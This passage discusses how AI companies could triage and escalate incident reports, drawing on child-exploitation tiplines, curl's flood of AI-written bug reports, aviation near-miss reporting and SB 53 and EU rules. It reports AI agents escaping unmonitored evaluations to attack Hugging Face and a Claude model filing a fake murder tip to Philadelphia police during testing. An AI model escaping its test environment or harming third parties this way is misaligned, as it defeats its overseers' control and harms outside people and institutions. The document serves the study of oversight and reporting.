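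Written reports are also harder to sort than monitor flags. A monitor scores every session the same way, and the team can raise the threshold if there are too many flags. A report might contain a full log of what happened or one angry sentence, and the sender may call it critical so that someone reads it. But a person can report things that no monitor will flag, such as a test that nobody is monitoring.

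### Millions of reports to the CyberTipline

The CyberTipline is the central US system for reporting online child exploitation. The Stanford Internet Observatory explains that federal law requires online platforms to report any child sexual abuse material they become aware of. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs the tipline and tries to locate the users involved so that the right police force can investigate.

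NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023. The total fell to 20.5 million in 2024, still about 56,000 a day, and those reports had nearly 63 million files attached, according to Thorn's *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline report says about child safety*. Part of the drop came from a change that let platforms bundle reports about the same viral image. The 2024 total was about 29.2 million when counted by incident.

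Stanford Internet Observatory's 2024 study, *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, drew on interviews with 66 people involved with the tipline. It calls the tipline enormously valuable because it leads to the rescue of children and the prosecution of offenders, but it found that police cannot accurately tell which reports to investigate first. HSToday's *Stanford report calls for overhaul of online child exploitation reporting system* adds that the volume of reports often overwhelms police and that many reports lack the detail they need.

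Some reports of child sexual abuse are false alarms, so Thorn overstates when it writes that each report reflects a child who has been harmed. Treating all reports as equally serious would make them harder to sort. According to Newser's *AI generated child sex abuse may swamp tip line*, one fix researchers proposed is for platforms to label widely shared memes so that police can separate them from material that deserves a closer look. The platform often knows that an image is going viral when an officer looking at a single report does not. An AI company should likewise use its report form to ask for information that the sender has and the reviewer would struggle to find, such as which account an agent was using.

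### AI-written reports to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data, and billions of devices use it. Its maintainers used to pay people who found security flaws. According to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, more than 15% of submissions once turned out to be real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Many of the bad reports were "AI slop", plausible text about flaws that did not exist.

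Stenberg has said that every report takes three or four people at least half an hour each. At 1.5 person-hours per report, the team spends about 10 person-hours per real flaw if 15% of reports describe real flaws, and 30 if only 5% do.

Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning reporters did little because they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, although people could still submit them.

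Even if Stenberg could have enforced a ban on AI, it would have kept out useful reports. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. By April 2026 he was describing less slop but a flood of reports, many of them good. Better models may therefore raise the share of valid reports without shortening the queue. A real flaw takes longer to handle than an invented one, because someone also has to fix it.

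### How aviation handles reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers report near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. The system receives around 100,000 reports in a typical year.

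Two experienced analysts screen each report, normally within three working days. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the people who can fix it. They combine reports about the same event into one record and select some for fuller analysis, which may include a phone call to the reporter. NASA then removes the names and returns the identifying part of the form to the reporter, stamped as proof that they filed the report.

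A pilot who accidentally broke a rule and reported it within 10 days can usually use that proof to avoid a penalty from the FAA, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Unlike curl's bounty, this protection gives people little reason to invent reports, since a pilot who has done nothing wrong has no penalty to avoid.

NASA removes the names from reports, so it can't later tell each reporter what happened. Instead, it publishes lessons from the reports in a monthly newsletter. An AI company could do better by giving an anonymous reporter a case number and a web page where they can check for a reply. Like NASA's system, it would also have to separate the people who receive reports from those who can punish the reporter, which is harder inside a single company.

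### The warnings from OpenAI's employees

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's partial reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees emailed OpenAI's executives months before the July break-in at Hugging Face. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

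The story reports that the employees received an answer, although it also says they "were ignored". The executives seem to have read the warning and put the release date first. That is a failure of priorities, and nothing published suggests they had too many warnings to read.

The employees were right about at least one gap, since OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the evaluations from which the agents escaped. Still, listening to the employees might not have prevented the break-in. Better monitoring would have produced more flags, but staff had already seen some of the agents' behavior in June and let the run continue.

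*OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a longer account of the Times story on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, includes a response from OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri. He said the company takes every security report seriously, has internal channels for concerns and acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers find. He also acknowledged that it needs to improve its safety practices faster, and said it had slowed some of its AI development.

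Two outside reports in the same account fit poorly with the claim of immediate action. In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI about a flaw that could have exposed employees' Slack messages. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, first disparaged how far the researchers had gone, then apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private chats on a compromised device. The report sat in the official bounty program until Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI, who responded promptly. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

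Wardle's report might have been waiting behind hundreds of bad ones, as happened at curl, or nobody may have been assigned to read it. OpenAI has not published the size of its bounty queue, so outsiders can't tell which. In either case, the report moved forward because Wardle knew the right people, and a stranger with an equally serious finding might still be waiting.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who say staff raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Managers who hear the same warning for years without seeing a disaster may start to treat it as a false alarm. A record of each warning would at least show whether the company had fixed the problem, accepted the risk or forgotten about it.

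Staff also have to believe that reporting is safe. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for a "breach of trust". The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information and that the firings were not about raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may keep quiet. The company could check for this by comparing the number of internal reports before and after the dismissals, especially those that weren't anonymous.

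### Three delays in the Philadelphia case

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form as if it might have information about a killing, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

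The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives most of the later dates. Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police described three delays together as a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" and called it unacceptable.

| Delay | Length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| From the false tip to its discovery | 72 days | Monitoring that covers the test and checks what the model submits |
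| From discovery to someone with authority to act | Unknown | A clear route for urgent cases |
| From that person to the police | Unknown | A prepared contact list and a rule about who may call |

The second and third delays together lasted nine days. The published accounts don't include the date the discovery reached someone who could decide to notify the police. The reviewer might have escalated it within an hour, and the company might then have spent more than a week checking facts and preparing to contact other agencies. Or the case might have waited in a queue for a week before a manager saw it and decided quickly.

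Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days, so faster escalation could have saved at most nine days. It is unclear from the accounts whether a monitor had flagged the session in July, and therefore whether this was a triage failure.

The spam filter limited the harm, but it also removed a chance of earlier discovery. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, so they could not warn the company. Anthropic says this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. The police replied that their own safeguards did not make the incident less serious. Both can be true, because the outcome depended on a filter Anthropic did not control.

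### What companies must report by law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines for these reports.

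| Source | Trigger | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage | 15 days |
| SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days |
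| SB 53 | Any of the above with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

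The California deadlines start when the company discovers an incident, and the European ones start when it learns that its model was involved. Neither set of deadlines limits the first delay in the Philadelphia case. A company that monitors less will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report, so regulators also need to check how companies look for them.

The false murder tip would probably not have required a report under California's SB 53, since it injured nobody and posed no catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in may not qualify either, because loss of control counts under that law only if it causes death or injury. The break-in fits the EU code's cyberattack category better.

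With triggers this high, company reports are unlikely to overwhelm the agencies. Lower triggers might be manageable too. Suppose, using California's count for OpenAI as a rough guide, that ten companies each reported 80 losses of control a year. An agency would then receive 800 reports a year, or about three per working day. If each report took four hours, two or three analysts could handle them.

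A duty to report every flag would be unworkable, because one company would send more than half a million reports a year at the rate Anthropic's monitor was raising flags in February. A lower reporting threshold should therefore apply only to incidents that a person has confirmed, and companies should report them on a short form that states what happened and whether it is still going on.

Penalties could still encourage over-reporting. A large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's reporting rule, but the law sets no penalty for sending too many reports. However, companies may also want to avoid attention, which would discourage them from reporting. California's first annual summary of the reports is due in 2027 and may give some idea of how many there are.

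SB 53 also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. This channel is more exposed to false reports, because an AI model can write a convincing one in seconds. If the channel fills up the way curl's did, the office should keep companies' reports in a separate queue so that they don't wait behind the public's.

### An intake procedure

A company can use one procedure for reports from employees, users and outside researchers, even if they arrive through different channels.

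1. Acknowledge the report at once with a case number and the date of the next reply. Software can do this, but the message should include a way to reach a person if someone is in danger.
2. Search for earlier reports and flags about the same event, and merge them into one case. Keep every reporter's name or case number attached, because each of them expects an answer.
3. Rate the severity from the facts, whatever label the reporter chose. If harm may be continuing, contain it before investigating further.
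4. Name one person as the owner. A team's inbox is not an owner.
5. Set deadlines for the first decision and the final answer, and pass the case to the owner's manager if either one slips.
6. Tell the reporter what the company decided and why, as far as privacy and security allow, and explain how to appeal.

Merging reports takes more care than merging repeated flags. Reports from three employees who independently saw an agent upload files are better evidence than a report from one, so a case should become more urgent as independent reports accumulate. But twenty nearly identical messages may all have been generated from the same AI prompt, in which case the duplicates add no evidence.

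To cope with low-quality reports, the team can ask outside researchers for evidence that is quick to check, such as a log or a short demonstration of the flaw, and review reports with evidence first. Someone should still read a random sample of the others, because a frightened user may have a real problem and not know how to document it.

The owner should not be someone whose deadline depends on dismissing the report. If the two OpenAI employees could have appealed to someone with no stake in the release date, that person might have agreed with the executives, but would have had to give written reasons. SB 53 already requires part of this for large developers. They must give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report them and monthly updates on the investigation, and must share the reports with their officers and directors at least every three months.

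Writing final replies to 200 reports a week, at five minutes each, takes about 17 hours. The team can send a standard answer to obvious junk and save detailed replies for people who supplied evidence or reported a danger. A reply such as "We looked at this and decided not to act, because the account had permission" is often enough. Giving the reason also lets the reporter correct the team if, for example, the permission expired last month.
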